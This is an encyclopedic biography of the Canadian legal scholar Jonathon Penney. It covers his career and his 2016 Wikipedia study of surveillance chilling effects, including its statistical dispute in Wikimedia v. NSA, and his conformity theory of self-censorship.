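# Jonathon Penney: career and research on surveillance, chilling effects and machine-learning law

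## Education, university posts and research affiliations

Jonathon Penney is a Canadian legal scholar and social scientist who studies how surveillance, law and technology affect what people are willing to say, read and do. He is an associate professor at York University's Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. His best-known works are a 2016 study of Wikipedia traffic after Edward Snowden's leaks about US government surveillance, and the book *Chilling Effects* (2025). He has also written about the legal position of researchers who attack machine-learning systems to find their weaknesses.

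A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or activity because of a law, a threat or surveillance. In Hendrix's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), an interview for Tech Policy Press, Penney gave the example of an airline passenger who realises that a stranger is reading over their shoulder, and who changes seats or turns away. The passenger is reacting to being watched, not to a rule or penalty. The term predates the internet; the US Supreme Court used it after the Second World War when it struck down overly broad anti-communist statutes.

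### Law degrees and early work

Penney comes from Halifax, Nova Scotia. His Osgoode Hall Law School faculty profile, *Jonathon Penney*, lists a BA and a law degree (JD) from Dalhousie University in Halifax, a master of laws (LLM) from Columbia, and a master's degree and doctorate from Oxford. He is a member of the Ontario and New York State bars.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, *Jonathon Penney*, instead credits him with a JD from Columbia and omits Dalhousie. The institute is at Columbia, which gives its version some weight, but this is probably a mistake. Osgoode, his employer, gives the full list of his degrees, and Citizen Lab (2011), introducing him as a new fellow, called him a Dalhousie graduate who had spent time at Columbia as a Fulbright Scholar. Lawyers with a Canadian JD who go on to an American law school normally take the one-year LLM. The institute also lists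 his Oxford doctorate as a PhD, although Oxford calls the degree a DPhil, so its wording on degrees is generally loose.

Penney seems to have studied at Oxford twice, with Columbia in between, although biographies tend to list Columbia first and Oxford second. In the author note to *Privacy and the New Virtualism* (2008), an article in a Yale law journal, he described himself as recently a postgraduate researcher in Oxford's law faculty on a Mackenzie King scholarship, a Canadian award for graduate study abroad. He did not mention Columbia. By November 2009, according to The Tyee's *Jonathon Penney*, he was teaching law in Wellington, New Zealand, and had lived and studied in both New York and Oxford. That would place his year at Columbia around 2008 or 2009, and his doctorate after Wellington.

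Penney also practised law before his doctorate. He handled civil litigation in Toronto as a federal government lawyer, according to 49th Shelf's *Jonathon Penney*, a biography from about 2012 or 2013. The Citizen Lab's 2011 notice also lists him as a former federal policy adviser. Neither source gives dates for this work.

In his early scholarship, Penney worked with theory and legal texts. In the 2008 article, he argued that privacy law was based on a picture of a person at a keyboard, with information about them held in databases elsewhere. He thought this picture missed how much of a person's identity online consists of this information, and he wanted lawyers to start from the person instead of the data. In the same author note, he thanked the staff of the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for the social study of the internet, where he later earned his doctorate.

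Penney held a research fellowship in internet law at Victoria University in Wellington from 2009 to 2010, funded by InternetNZ, a non-profit that coordinates the internet's development in New Zealand. Governments were then considering laws to cut off the connections of people who repeatedly infringed copyright, and Penney asked whether New Zealanders had a right to stay connected. In the resulting paper, *Open Connectivity, Open Data* (2012), he found a basis for such a right in section 14 of the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act, which protects the freedom to "seek, receive, and impart information". He read it as a negative right, which protects people from interference but does not oblige the state to supply a connection. He also preferred the word "connectivity" to "access", because access to a heavily censored network may be worth little. In a companion article, *Internet Access Rights*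 (2011), he traced similar ideas in a United Nations report back to post-war arguments about the free flow of information.

His doctoral project addressed questions like what people do when a government threatens to disconnect or watch them, which the earlier work had not measured.

### The Oxford doctorate

By May 2011 Penney was a doctoral student at Oxford, studying how laws and regulatory schemes chill online expression. The Citizen Lab's notice gives the example of takedown notices, which demand that a website or host remove material. He was already studying chilling effects two years before the Snowden leaks, which gave the project a new case.

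Penney was near the end of a fellowship at Harvard in June 2013, when the first Snowden disclosures were published. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, a chapter of his book, he recalls packing up a shared apartment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to return to Oxford, and wondering as he read the news whether the surveillance would change people's behaviour and deter them from exercising their rights.

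Penney's thesis, *Chilling effects in the internet age* (2015), consists of three case studies and is "an empirical legal investigation", according to its abstract. His supervisor was very likely Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute, because a library catalogue entry lists V. Nash as the other contributor and Oxford's own record lists only a supervisor besides the author. Nash hosted him when he returned to speak about his book in February 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Chilling Effects* announcement. The catalogue dates the thesis to 2015 and Osgoode dates the doctorate, which he took at Balliol College, to 2016, which would fit if he submitted in one year and graduated in the next. A biography attached to a 2017–18 issue of a Columbia journal, the Journal of International Affairs' *Jonathon Penney*, still describes him as working on the degree, but it repeats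 the 2011 notice almost word for word and was years out of date.

While at Oxford he also coordinated the Privacy Value Networks Project, a study of data privacy across several universities with British public research funding.

### The Citizen Lab

Penney's longest research affiliation began in the summer of 2011, when he went to Toronto as a Google Policy Fellow. The programme placed students interested in internet policy at public interest organisations for a summer, and Penney's placement was at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto's Munk School (Google, 2011). The political scientist Ron Deibert directs the lab.

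The lab studies internet censorship, surveillance and spyware through technical investigation and legal and policy analysis. *Planet Netsweeper*, a report listed among Penney's publications on Citizen Lab's *Jon Penney* page, is a fair example of this approach. The researchers mapped where in the world networks ran filtering systems from Netsweeper, a Canadian company, then verified that internet providers in ten countries were using the systems to censor what ordinary subscribers could see. The legal part of the report, which was Penney's side of the work, covered the company's responsibilities and Citizen Lab's view of what international human rights law requires of the Canadian government. He has also written for the lab on commercial spyware and Canadian technology exports, and in earlier years he commented on cyberwar, Canada's security agencies and political parties' access to voters'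 personal information.

During that first summer he helped lead the Transparency Project, which pressed companies to disclose how often governments asked them for users' data. The project belonged to the OpenNet Initiative, a partnership that tracked internet filtering around the world. The initiative's partners included the Citizen Lab and Harvard's Berkman Center (Price 2012, *Internet Filtering and Censorship*), so the post put Penney in contact with a Harvard network a year before he joined it.

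Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer who later co-wrote Penney's papers on machine learning, also wrote posts for the OpenNet Initiative's blog in June and July 2011 (Albert, 2011). The two may have met then, but their overlap on the project does not prove it.

The link with Deibert is firmer. He and Penney wrote an article with Sarah McKune and Lex Gill on human rights by design, the idea of building products so that they are harder to use to violate rights. Deibert cites it in the notes to the chapter *So, You Are Paid by the Aga Khan?* in his book *Chasing Shadows*. In a blurb on the bookseller Better Read's page for Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, Deibert calls him "the world's leading authority on 'chilling effects'". The blurb is weak evidence of Penney's standing because it comes from a co-author and colleague, but it does show how close their working relationship is.

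Penney is now a senior research fellow at the lab. In November 2026, the lab reported testimony in which he argued that artificial intelligence is making human rights abuses easier and activism harder.

### Dalhousie, Harvard and the citizen-science lab

In 2012 Penney began teaching at Dalhousie's Schulich School of Law, where he had trained, and became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center. *Jon Penney*, a RightsCon conference biography from about 2018, lists him as an assistant professor at Dalhousie and dates his time at Berkman, first as a fellow and then as an affiliate, from 2012 to 2015. He later returned to the centre as a faculty associate, a position he still holds.

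The centre brings together people from law, computing and the social sciences to work on internet policy. Penney's first project there examined the international law and politics of earlier "information wars" for lessons on resisting internet censorship. He gave a talk on it in February 2013 and had also presented the theme at a workshop on free and open communications, held alongside a computer-security conference. In April 2016 he spoke at Harvard again, this time on his doctoral research into how laws and surveillance affect people online. The Berkman Klein Center also lists two of his early pieces on attacks against machine-learning systems, from April and July 2020, and the second is in the center's own online collection.

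Bruce Schneier, a computer security writer and researcher who has also been a fellow at the centre, co-wrote those pieces. His collaboration with Penney has since extended beyond machine learning. In 2026 they published an opinion article on chilling effects in *The Conversation*.

In January 2018 Penney moved further into experimental social science when he became a research associate of CivilServant, a citizen science project at the MIT Media Lab in which members of online communities helped to design and run studies of their own platforms. J. Nathan Matias founded the project, which grew into the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, where Penney remains a research associate. In April 2025 Penney and Matias published a commentary on science and causality in technology litigation. They wrote it in response to a 2023 lawsuit alleging that Meta's social media platforms harm young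 users' mental health, a claim that depends on what researchers can show about cause and effect.

Princeton CITP's *Jonathan Penney* also lists an affiliation with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in 2018–2019. Penney later returned to Harvard as a visiting scholar at the Institute for Rebooting Social Media and as a fellow of a project on technology and social change at the Shorenstein Center, a media and politics research centre. Biographies differ on his Shorenstein title. The Berkman Klein Center gives "Senior Research Fellow", while Boston University School of Law's *Book Talk* gives "Visiting Research Fellow". The Berkman Klein title is safer to use because both that center and Shorenstein are part of Harvard.

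### Osgoode Hall, awards and advisory work

Penney moved from Dalhousie to Osgoode in July 2020. York University appointed him York Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance, and the Law from 1 July 2025, according to the university's *York U elevates research excellence with appointment of York Research Chairs*. The internal scheme is modelled on the federal Canada Research Chairs. Its chairs last five years, can be renewed, and bring extra research funding. Penney holds a Tier 2 chair, which is for emerging research leaders. Tier 1 chairs are for established leaders who are already full professors.

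His two main paper prizes come from different fields. In 2020 his research on the chilling effects of online surveillance won the Reidenberg–Kerr Paper Award at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, a meeting of privacy academics at Berkeley. In 2024 his work on the legal risks of adversarial attacks on generative AI, which are deliberate attempts to make such systems misbehave, won the Spotlight Paper Award from the Generative AI and the Law workshop. The workshop was in Vienna, as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The award shows that his legal work had found readers among people who build generative AI. He has also served on the workshop's programme committee.

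Penney sits on the advisory board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a non-profit that combats online abuse, and advises the Law Commission of Ontario's project on AI in government decisions about individuals. He also helps steer the free-communications workshop where he once presented his work on censorship, and an annual conference for Canadian technology-law scholars.

Penney's book appeared online on 20 November 2025, the date Cambridge University Press gives for its *Introduction* (Penney, 2025), but the Berkman Klein Center's profile dates the book to 2026. The *Virginia Journal of Law and Technology* held a symposium on the book in February 2026 and had published a special issue about it by late November.

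## Measuring chilling effects with web traffic and surveys

Before Penney tried to measure surveillance chill, US courts had mostly refused to count it as an injury. Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued that the Army's collection of information on civilians chilled their speech. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because a "subjective 'chill'" was not an adequate substitute for a specific present or threatened harm. It relied on *Laird* in February 2013 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Five justices found the plaintiffs' fear of future interception too speculative and treated the costs of avoiding it as a self-inflicted injury.

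Scholars also had doubts, which Penney reviewed in his 2016 article, *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*. Frederick Schauer, who wrote the classic account of the theory in 1978, thought its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Leslie Kendrick called the evidence "flimsy" in 2013. Chilling effects are hard to measure because researchers have to know what people would have said or read if they had not been deterred. Asking them is not enough, because anyone can claim to have been chilled, and people tend to express more concern about privacy than they act on.

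Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after the Snowden leaks of June 2013 and found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%. But Google released only scaled figures, and the study's data ended in December 2013. Penney applied their method to Wikipedia, which publishes raw counts of page views.

### How the Wikipedia study worked

Penney chose articles that people might avoid if they thought the government was watching, using a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. From the list's "terrorism" category, he selected 48 English Wikipedia articles, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "jihad", but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment". He did not assume that readers knew about the list.

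To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney recruited 415 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to get into trouble for reading about it, how private it was, and whether they would delete their browser history afterwards. The averages were all about 2. They also rated whether they would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and that average was higher, at 2.62. This is below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical topic was only mildly sensitive. But the topics varied widely, with "improvised explosive device" scoring 3.46 on avoidance and "Nigeria" 2.07.

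He then added up the views of all the articles for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. The 32 monthly totals came to about 81 million views.

His method, an interrupted time series, compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a dated event. He fitted a segmented regression, in effect two straight lines that can break at June 2013:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁·time + β₂·intervention + β₃·postslope + εₜ

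Yₜ is the total number of views in month t. "Time" counts the months from the start, "intervention" switches from 0 to 1 at the break, and "postslope" counts the months after it. The coefficients have these meanings:

- β₀ is the level of views at the start.
- β₁ is the monthly growth before the leaks.
- β₂ is the sudden jump or fall at the break.
- β₃ is the change in monthly growth afterwards, so the slope of the second line is β₁ + β₃.

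The last term, εₜ, is the difference between the data and the lines. The first line, extended past June 2013, is the estimate of what would have happened without the leaks. Most of the later dispute is about whether that estimate is good.

### The drop, and why accounts of it differ

With all 48 articles included, views fell by 995,085 at the break. The change in trend was not statistically significant, and views kept rising slowly from the lower level.

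Two months distorted this result. In November 2012 and July 2014, during wars in Gaza, the article on Hamas drew 928,533 and 1,220,490 views, compared with an average of 71,912 in the other months. Penney reran the regression without that article. The immediate fall shrank to 693,617 views, but in this regression the trend reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092.

Removing the article was reasonable, since a war is an obvious reason to look up Hamas. But the evidence for a lasting effect depends on removing it, because July 2014 is the second-to-last month in the series, and an extreme value so near the end strongly affects the slope.

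The published percentages differ because Penney used different sets of articles and divided by different baselines. He recalculated several of them in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), a statement he wrote for a lawsuit against the NSA.

| Articles | Compared with | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| All 48, simple averages | Average month before June 2013 | 19% |
| All 48, regression | Views in May 2013 | 34%, reported as "over 30%" |
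| All 48, regression | Views predicted for June 2013 | 31% |
| 47, without Hamas | Views in May 2013 | 24%, reported as "just under 25%" |
| 47, without Hamas | Views predicted for June 2013 | 23% |
| 30 most sensitive | Views predicted for May 2013 | 26% |

Penney gives the first figure as 19.5%, but his averages work out to 19%. A figure of "nearly 30 percent" also circulates but matches none of these, and may come from the draft he posted in April 2016 and revised until that September. The 23% figure is the best single summary of the regression because it leaves out the war and compares June with the forecast for June. The declaration also wrongly gives the loss after June as 67,513 views a month, which is the change in slope (β₃), not the slope itself.

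### Comparison articles

None of these figures is adjusted for changes in Wikipedia's overall traffic. Penney found that total views of English Wikipedia also fell in June 2013, by about 15%. He subtracted this from the fall of just under 25% and concluded that about 10 percentage points remained, twice the Google result.

That comparison was uneven because his terrorism data covered only desktop views, while the Wikipedia total included mobile views. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, praised his careful method but pointed out that mobile views were gradually replacing desktop ones. In 2018 Penney repeated the comparison with desktop data. This time the general fall was 16%. Views of the 47 articles fell 7 percentage points more than that, and views of the most sensitive ones fell 10 points more.

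In the 2016 version, Wikipedia as a whole kept growing after the leaks. In the desktop data, it went from gaining about 71 million views a month to losing about 20 million, so part of the reversal that Penney had attributed to surveillance was happening across the site. He replied that the most sensitive articles declined much faster, by 2% a month compared with 0.22%.

He also chose three groups of articles that should not have worried readers:

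- **Infrastructure:** 34 articles, such as "bridge" and "power outage", fell by only 2% in June, which was not significant.
- **Popular pages:** 26 of the most-viewed articles showed no significant change.
- **Domestic security:** 25 articles, mostly on government agencies, showed no significant change either.

The security group is the closest match in subject to the terrorism articles. When Penney removed two outlying articles, on the FBI and the United Nations, traffic to the remaining 23 fell by about 19%. He describes this fall as not statistically significant, but the p-value in his table is 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. The effect disappeared once he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, while the fall in the terrorism articles remained after the same correction.

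In 2016 he also ran a separate regression for each group of articles and compared which results were statistically significant. This is weaker than testing whether traffic to the terrorism articles fell more than traffic to the others. In 2018 he came closer to that test by controlling for Wikipedia's overall traffic, and still found a statistically significant 20% fall in traffic to the 47 terrorism articles.

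Penney acknowledged other limits. He had no true control group, because the surveillance could have affected everyone. He could not tell where readers lived, or whether they had read the same material elsewhere instead. His data ended in August 2014, so he could not confirm that the effect was permanent.

### The government's answer in Wikimedia v. NSA

The most detailed reanalysis came from a court case. In March 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the NSA over "Upstream" surveillance on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations. Under Upstream, the NSA taps the high-capacity cables that carry internet traffic. Penney gave unpaid expert evidence for Wikimedia in December 2018, concluding that public awareness of NSA programmes, including Upstream, was "highly likely" to have had a large-scale chilling effect on Wikipedia's users.

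The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. His main objection, restated in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), was that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks. He suggested the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April as one possible reason for the peak.

The Boston bombing is a serious problem for the study because people who turned to Wikipedia after it, in April and May, appear at the very end of the "before" period. Their visits tilt the trend line for that period upwards, which raises the forecast for June and makes the fall look larger. The four articles rated most sensitive were "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate", all subjects that people might look up after a bombing. Penney had removed the Hamas article because of a war, but his main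 analysis made no similar allowance for the Boston bombing.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that his model did not need a peak in May because it tested for a fall below the earlier trend. He compared a break in June with breaks in March, April and May. For each version, he left out one month at a time, refitted the model and measured the errors. By his count, June did best in 46 of 48 tests. In the other two, it did not beat May, though the errors were close.

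Salzberg found several faults with this. Some of the tests were duplicates, because a regression on total views is the same as one on average views in different units. Leaving out single months is also a poor check on a time series, where each month is related to its neighbours. More importantly, Penney had only compared one single-break model with another. Salzberg had objected that no single break could account for bombings, school holidays and other news, and the new tests did not address that objection.

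Penney also tried to adjust for the spike in the "ammonium nitrate" article by replacing its April figure, 138,363 views, with the average of March and May. Salzberg objected that statisticians replace a figure this way when it is wrong, and this one was not. He was right about that, but Penney had left the article out of his 2016 analysis of the most sensitive group and still found a fall of 26%.

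Seasonal changes in readership also complicate the comparison. A Wikimedia representative had testified that English Wikipedia's readership dips in summer, when schools are out, and the study's before-and-after dividing point is in June. Penney saw no reason to expect large seasonal swings in reading about terrorism. Subtracting the decline in Wikipedia's overall readership corrects for some of the seasonal effect, but only if terrorism articles follow the same seasonal pattern as the rest of the site.

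Not all of Salzberg's criticisms hold up. He reran the regression on the 47 articles separately instead of on their combined total. The estimated fall was identical but no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.077). But his regression gave every article the same baseline, so it counted the permanent gap between heavily read and obscure pages as unexplained noise. In his own output, differences between articles account for about 93% of that noise. A model with a separate baseline for each article would remove that share, so the lost significance is poor evidence against a fall. Salzberg himself said this version of the model was incorrect too.

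Salzberg's argument about the long term was stronger. Mobile phones accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia views in January 2012 and 32% by August 2014. This gradual shift would not produce a sudden fall in June, but it would lower the desktop trend afterwards. Salzberg made a rough correction for mobile use, extended the series to 2018, and found views in 2015 and 2016 at or above their earlier levels. Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor after the leaks, had also found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly".

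The Google study does not settle the matter because Marthews and Tucker used the same month and the same government list, so a bombing in April could have affected their results too. According to Penney, they reported a 4% fall in the version they published in 2017. Salzberg noted that the effect seemed smaller and not statistically significant in one of their analyses with more control variables.

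The evidence supports the claim that traffic to the articles studied fell more in June 2013 than traffic to Wikipedia overall. The evidence that surveillance caused all of the difference is weaker, and the evidence that the effect lasted is the weakest. As Salzberg pointed out, monthly totals also cannot separate the effect of Upstream, the only programme at issue in the lawsuit, from that of the other programmes in the news that month.

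### How the case ended

The court fight over standing was mainly about interception. A district judge dismissed the case in October 2015, finding the plaintiffs' claims too speculative. The appeals court revived Wikimedia's part of the case and sent it back for evidence on three points. Midpage's case summary, *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, lists these as whether Wikimedia's traffic crossed every international link, whether the NSA monitored at least one link, and whether it had to copy all the text-based traffic on a monitored link. None of these points concerned lost readers. *Wikimedia Opposition to MSJ* (2018), the Wikimedia Foundation brief that Penney's declaration accompanied, likewise began with the "virtual certainty" that the NSA was copying some of Wikimedia's communications.

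The district court ruled for the government again. On the second appeal, in 2021, the judges found a genuine dispute about standing, according to Midpage's *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA/CSS*. Wikimedia still lost because the government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on national security grounds. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Penney had hoped in 2016 that his findings would help plaintiffs get past *Clapper*, but the privilege decided this case, and the courts did not rule on whether Upstream was lawful.

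### Surveys and copyright notices

In a 2017 survey published in *Internet Policy Review*, Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. These included government and corporate surveillance, a law against cyberbullying, and a personal legal notice alleging copyright infringement.

In his 2018 declaration, Penney reported what respondents said they would do if they knew the government might be watching: 62% would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, 60% would be less likely to share things they had made, and 78% would be more careful with their searches. People who had followed the news about the NSA more closely reported a stronger effect. Of the situations in the survey, government surveillance and personal legal notices deterred people most. Women and younger people were more likely to say they would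 hold back.

Unlike page views, a survey links each answer to a person, so Penney could compare men with women, or people who knew about the NSA with people who did not. He could also compare different threats, while the Wikipedia data contained only one event. But the survey answers were people's predictions about themselves, a weakness for which Penney had criticised earlier surveys in 2016. The Wikipedia data recorded what people did in 2013 without knowing they were part of a study, though their reasons have to be inferred. The 78% who expected to be more careful and the net fall in views of 7 to 10 points do not contradict each other, because someone can search more carefully and still read the article.

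An experiment avoids some of these problems. Penney's declaration cites one by Elizabeth Stoycheff, who reminded some participants that their online activity might be intercepted. They became less willing to express political views, especially if they thought their views were unpopular. Outside events such as a bombing or a summer holiday can't explain a difference between groups in the same experiment, although a reminder on a screen is a much smaller event than the Snowden leaks.

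Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, copyright holders can send takedown notices, and software now sends many of them automatically. Each notice is a threat directed at a specific target on a known date. Penney examined the effect of these notices on users in *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019). He also worked with J. Nathan Matias and others on a study of Twitter users before and after a takedown notice, and preliminary results suggested that users posted less afterwards. Because notices reach different people on different days, a single news event is less likely to explain the whole pattern than in the Wikipedia study. However, recipients are not a random sample, and many may have been posting unusually heavily just before they received a notice.

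Penney and Matias discussed the legal side of such evidence in *Science and Causality in Technology Litigation* (2025), a commentary prompted by the lawsuit over Meta's platforms and young users' mental health. In such injury cases, US courts commonly ask whether a product can cause the harm, and then whether it harmed this particular plaintiff. Data like Penney's page views could help with the first question but cannot answer the second, because a monthly total does not identify any individual reader who stayed away.

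## Explaining why people self-censor and conform

Traffic counts can show that people held back, but not why. American legal scholars have mostly explained it as fear of punishment or fear of exposure. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) argues that both explanations are too narrow and offers a third, a conformity theory, which he expanded into his 2025 book.

### Fear of punishment and fear of exposure

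The legal explanation comes from Schauer's 1978 article. For example, a columnist who wants to accuse a mayor of corruption may be sure that she is right but still fear being sued. Courts make mistakes, especially when laws are vague, and even a successful defence costs money. So she weighs what she would gain by publishing against the chance of losing in court, the size of the penalty and her legal bills. If the risks outweigh the gain, she keeps quiet about something she had a right to say. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it worried that Alabama's libel law would deter true criticism of officials as well as false. Schauer called his theory a branch of decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under risk.

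Penney thinks few people choose like this. Most people know little about the law, and many psychology experiments suggest that they do not calculate the way the theory requires. One review of research on criminal deterrence put the effect of sanctions at "modest to negligible". He also argues that Schauer's theory cannot explain the fall in Wikipedia traffic, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and the press had reported no arrests for it.

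The Wikipedia argument is weaker than it looks. Earlier in the same article, Penney grants that someone who fears punishment might also fear police surveillance, since monitoring raises the risk of a false accusation. A person about to read about car bombs could reason the same way. The deterrence research is also mostly about people who break the law, while a chilling effect concerns people who stay well within it. Newspaper columnists may take libel law very seriously even if burglars ignore the criminal code.

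The privacy explanation is mainly the work of Daniel Solove, who developed it in 2006 and 2007, after governments had expanded surveillance in response to the September 11 attacks. He argued that people also fear what a watcher might do with information about them. The information could leak and embarrass them, help a thief steal their identity, or put them on a watch list. Solove added that widespread surveillance harms a whole society, much as pollution does, because people sense how much power the watchers have.

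Penney accepts that this account easily explains the Wikipedia result. He objects that Solove still assumes people are weighing risks, and that people also change their behaviour when they have no privacy to lose. In some experiments, a picture of eyes on a wall was enough to change how people behaved. He concedes that Solove's remarks on the wider atmosphere of surveillance already go beyond deterrence, so their views are closer than Penney's labels suggest.

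### How the conformity theory works

Penney starts with someone who wants to say or do something lawful but is unsure, perhaps because the law is vague or they don't know whether anyone is watching. People in that position tend to look at what others do, which the psychologist Robert Cialdini calls "social proof". They copy others partly because the majority is often right and partly to avoid disapproval. So they do what they believe other people would do in their place, even if that belief is mistaken.

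Chilling effects sometimes silence people, but more often, according to Penney, they lead people to speak or act in ways that fit the norm. For example, a nervous employee may praise a policy she dislikes, which a count of silenced critics would miss. Penney calls this side of chilling effects "productive", a term he borrows from the legal scholar Julie Cohen.

Kaminski and Witnov (2015) had already argued in *The Conforming Effect* that surveillance pushes people towards the perceived norms of their group, even when they are unaware of it. Penney extended the argument to vague laws, personal legal threats and online abuse, and treated people's responses to all of them as one kind of behaviour.

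The book's introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, names four factors that cause or strengthen a chill:

- **Observation:** someone is watching, or may be.
- **Uncertainty:** people do not know what the law forbids or what happens to their data.
- **Personalisation:** the threat targets a particular person or group.
- **Power and authority:** the threat comes from someone who can carry it out, such as a government or a large company.

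Penney distinguishes chilling effects from ordinary conformity by the strength of the threat. In his view, threats also compound, so surveillance combined with a vague law has a stronger chilling effect than either alone. He thinks the tendency to conform under threat evolved because people who stayed with the group when in danger were more likely to survive, and that their descendants conform without always noticing.

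The theory implies that closely watched people with little power will hold back most. Penney's example is Chula Vista, a Californian border city where police began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018 and have since flown them about 20,000 times. *WIRED* magazine found that poorer neighbourhoods had more drones overhead, and some residents said they were afraid to use their own gardens. The flight data show that exposure was unequal, but the only evidence of unequal chilling is the residents' accounts, and nobody seems to have compared behaviour between rich and poor areas. Karen Levy, in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a 2022 response in the same law review, found Penney's argument persuasive and valued the new empirical questions it raised.

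### One example under the three accounts

Suppose a woman belongs to an online forum whose members post harsh attacks on their town council. She learns that the police read the forum, and the state passes a law against "abusive" posts without defining the word. All three accounts allow that what she writes may change, but they differ on what would change it again.

| What happens next | Fear of punishment | Fear of exposure | Conformity |
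|---|---|---|---|
| A court rules that posts like hers are legal | She posts as before | She still holds back, because the police are still reading | She relaxes a little, because she is less uncertain but still watched |
| The police stop reading, but the law stays vague | She still holds back, because the council could report her | She posts as before | She relaxes a little, because she is still unsure of the law |
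| She finds that other members expect even harsher posts | No change | No change | She becomes harsher |

The last row separates Penney most clearly from the others. If people fear only punishment or exposure, being watched should make them more careful. In his 2026 interview with Hendrix, Penney said that being watched can also make people more abusive if their group values abuse. He thinks this helps to explain political polarisation. A test would have to rule out the possibility that the woman saw other members post harsher attacks without being punished and simply concluded that the risk was low, which Schauer could explain just as well.

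### The psychological evidence

Muzafer Sherif ran the classic experiment on uncertainty in the 1930s. He put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was still and only appeared to move, so nobody could work out a right answer. People's estimates varied when they answered alone. When they answered aloud in groups of three, they converged on a shared figure, and they kept to it when they were later tested alone.

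Sherif's result is good evidence that people rely on one another when they are unsure. But his participants were not threatened and had no opinions about the light that they might have wanted to hide. Applying his result to state surveillance is an inference, and Penney presents it as one, writing that it "would make sense" for such findings to apply to chilling effects.

The experiments with pictures of eyes are closer to surveillance but less reliable. In some of them, people lied less or gave more money when eyes were on display. Stefanie Northover and colleagues then ran two meta-analyses of the generosity studies and found no increase. Penney reports this, but cites later work that found an effect when participants also knew what others had given, and a separate meta-analysis on antisocial behaviour. His answer is fair, but the effect is still too disputed to be his main counterexample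 to Solove.

Some of his evidence comes from online behavior. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 86% of Americans it surveyed were willing to discuss the Snowden revelations in person, while only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them there. This fits the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence" theory, which holds that people who think they are in the minority go quiet, making the majority look bigger than it is and silencing more people. Studies of Facebook users also found that they often dropped a post because it might offend part of a mixed audience.

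In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) come closer to testing conformity itself. In online experiments in 2021 and 2023, they asked Americans for their views on gender and race, and whether they would publish them. Participants with progressive views were more willing to publish. People who knew that their answers might appear online also expressed less conservative views. The prospect of an audience thus changed both what people said and whether they would say it in public, as Penney would expect. Participants may still have been weighing the risk of a backlash, however, and the pressure came from the public rather than from government or law.

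Other evidence in Penney's work fits the privacy account at least as well. The book's introduction reports a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested data from Facebook profiles. About 42% said they had changed how they used Facebook: 25% censored their posts, 19% posted less, 19% changed their privacy settings and 10% deleted or deactivated their accounts. These are ways of hiding or leaving, and none shows anyone moving towards a norm. A study he cites found that use of the private search engine DuckDuckGo rose after the Snowden leaks, but this doesn't show movement towards a norm either, because people who switch search engines may go on reading what they read before.

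Penney's Wikipedia data do not show a move towards a norm either. His claim that chilling effects *usually* produce conforming speech therefore rests on general research into conformity. Nobody has yet counted how often chilling effects lead to silence and how often they lead to conforming speech.

### Governments, companies and online mobs

Much of the book is about people who create chilling effects on purpose, and Penney gives a long history of this in the United States. Between 1917 and 1921, two-thirds of the states passed vague sedition laws aimed at the labour movement. In the McCarthy era, officials published lists of alleged communists so that employers would dismiss them. Companies have sued their critics to quieten them, a tactic that two Denver professors named the SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") in the 1980s.

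He argues that new technology makes such tactics cheaper and more personal, and that governments and companies often work together on them. One of his examples is Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded his apartment, supposedly because he had used a megaphone at a protest. They had a facial recognition report that included a photo from his Instagram. The police later confirmed they had used the technology but gave no details. Penney suspects they used Clearview AI, which had built its system from billions of photos taken from social media.

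A court eventually dismissed the charges, but Ingram toned down his activism, withdrew from social events and declined what he called a dream job. His story is strong evidence that a targeted threat from a powerful institution can do lasting damage, but weaker evidence that it makes people conform. Ingram said he was struggling psychologically and expected to fail at the job, and it is hard to see which norm he followed by refusing it.

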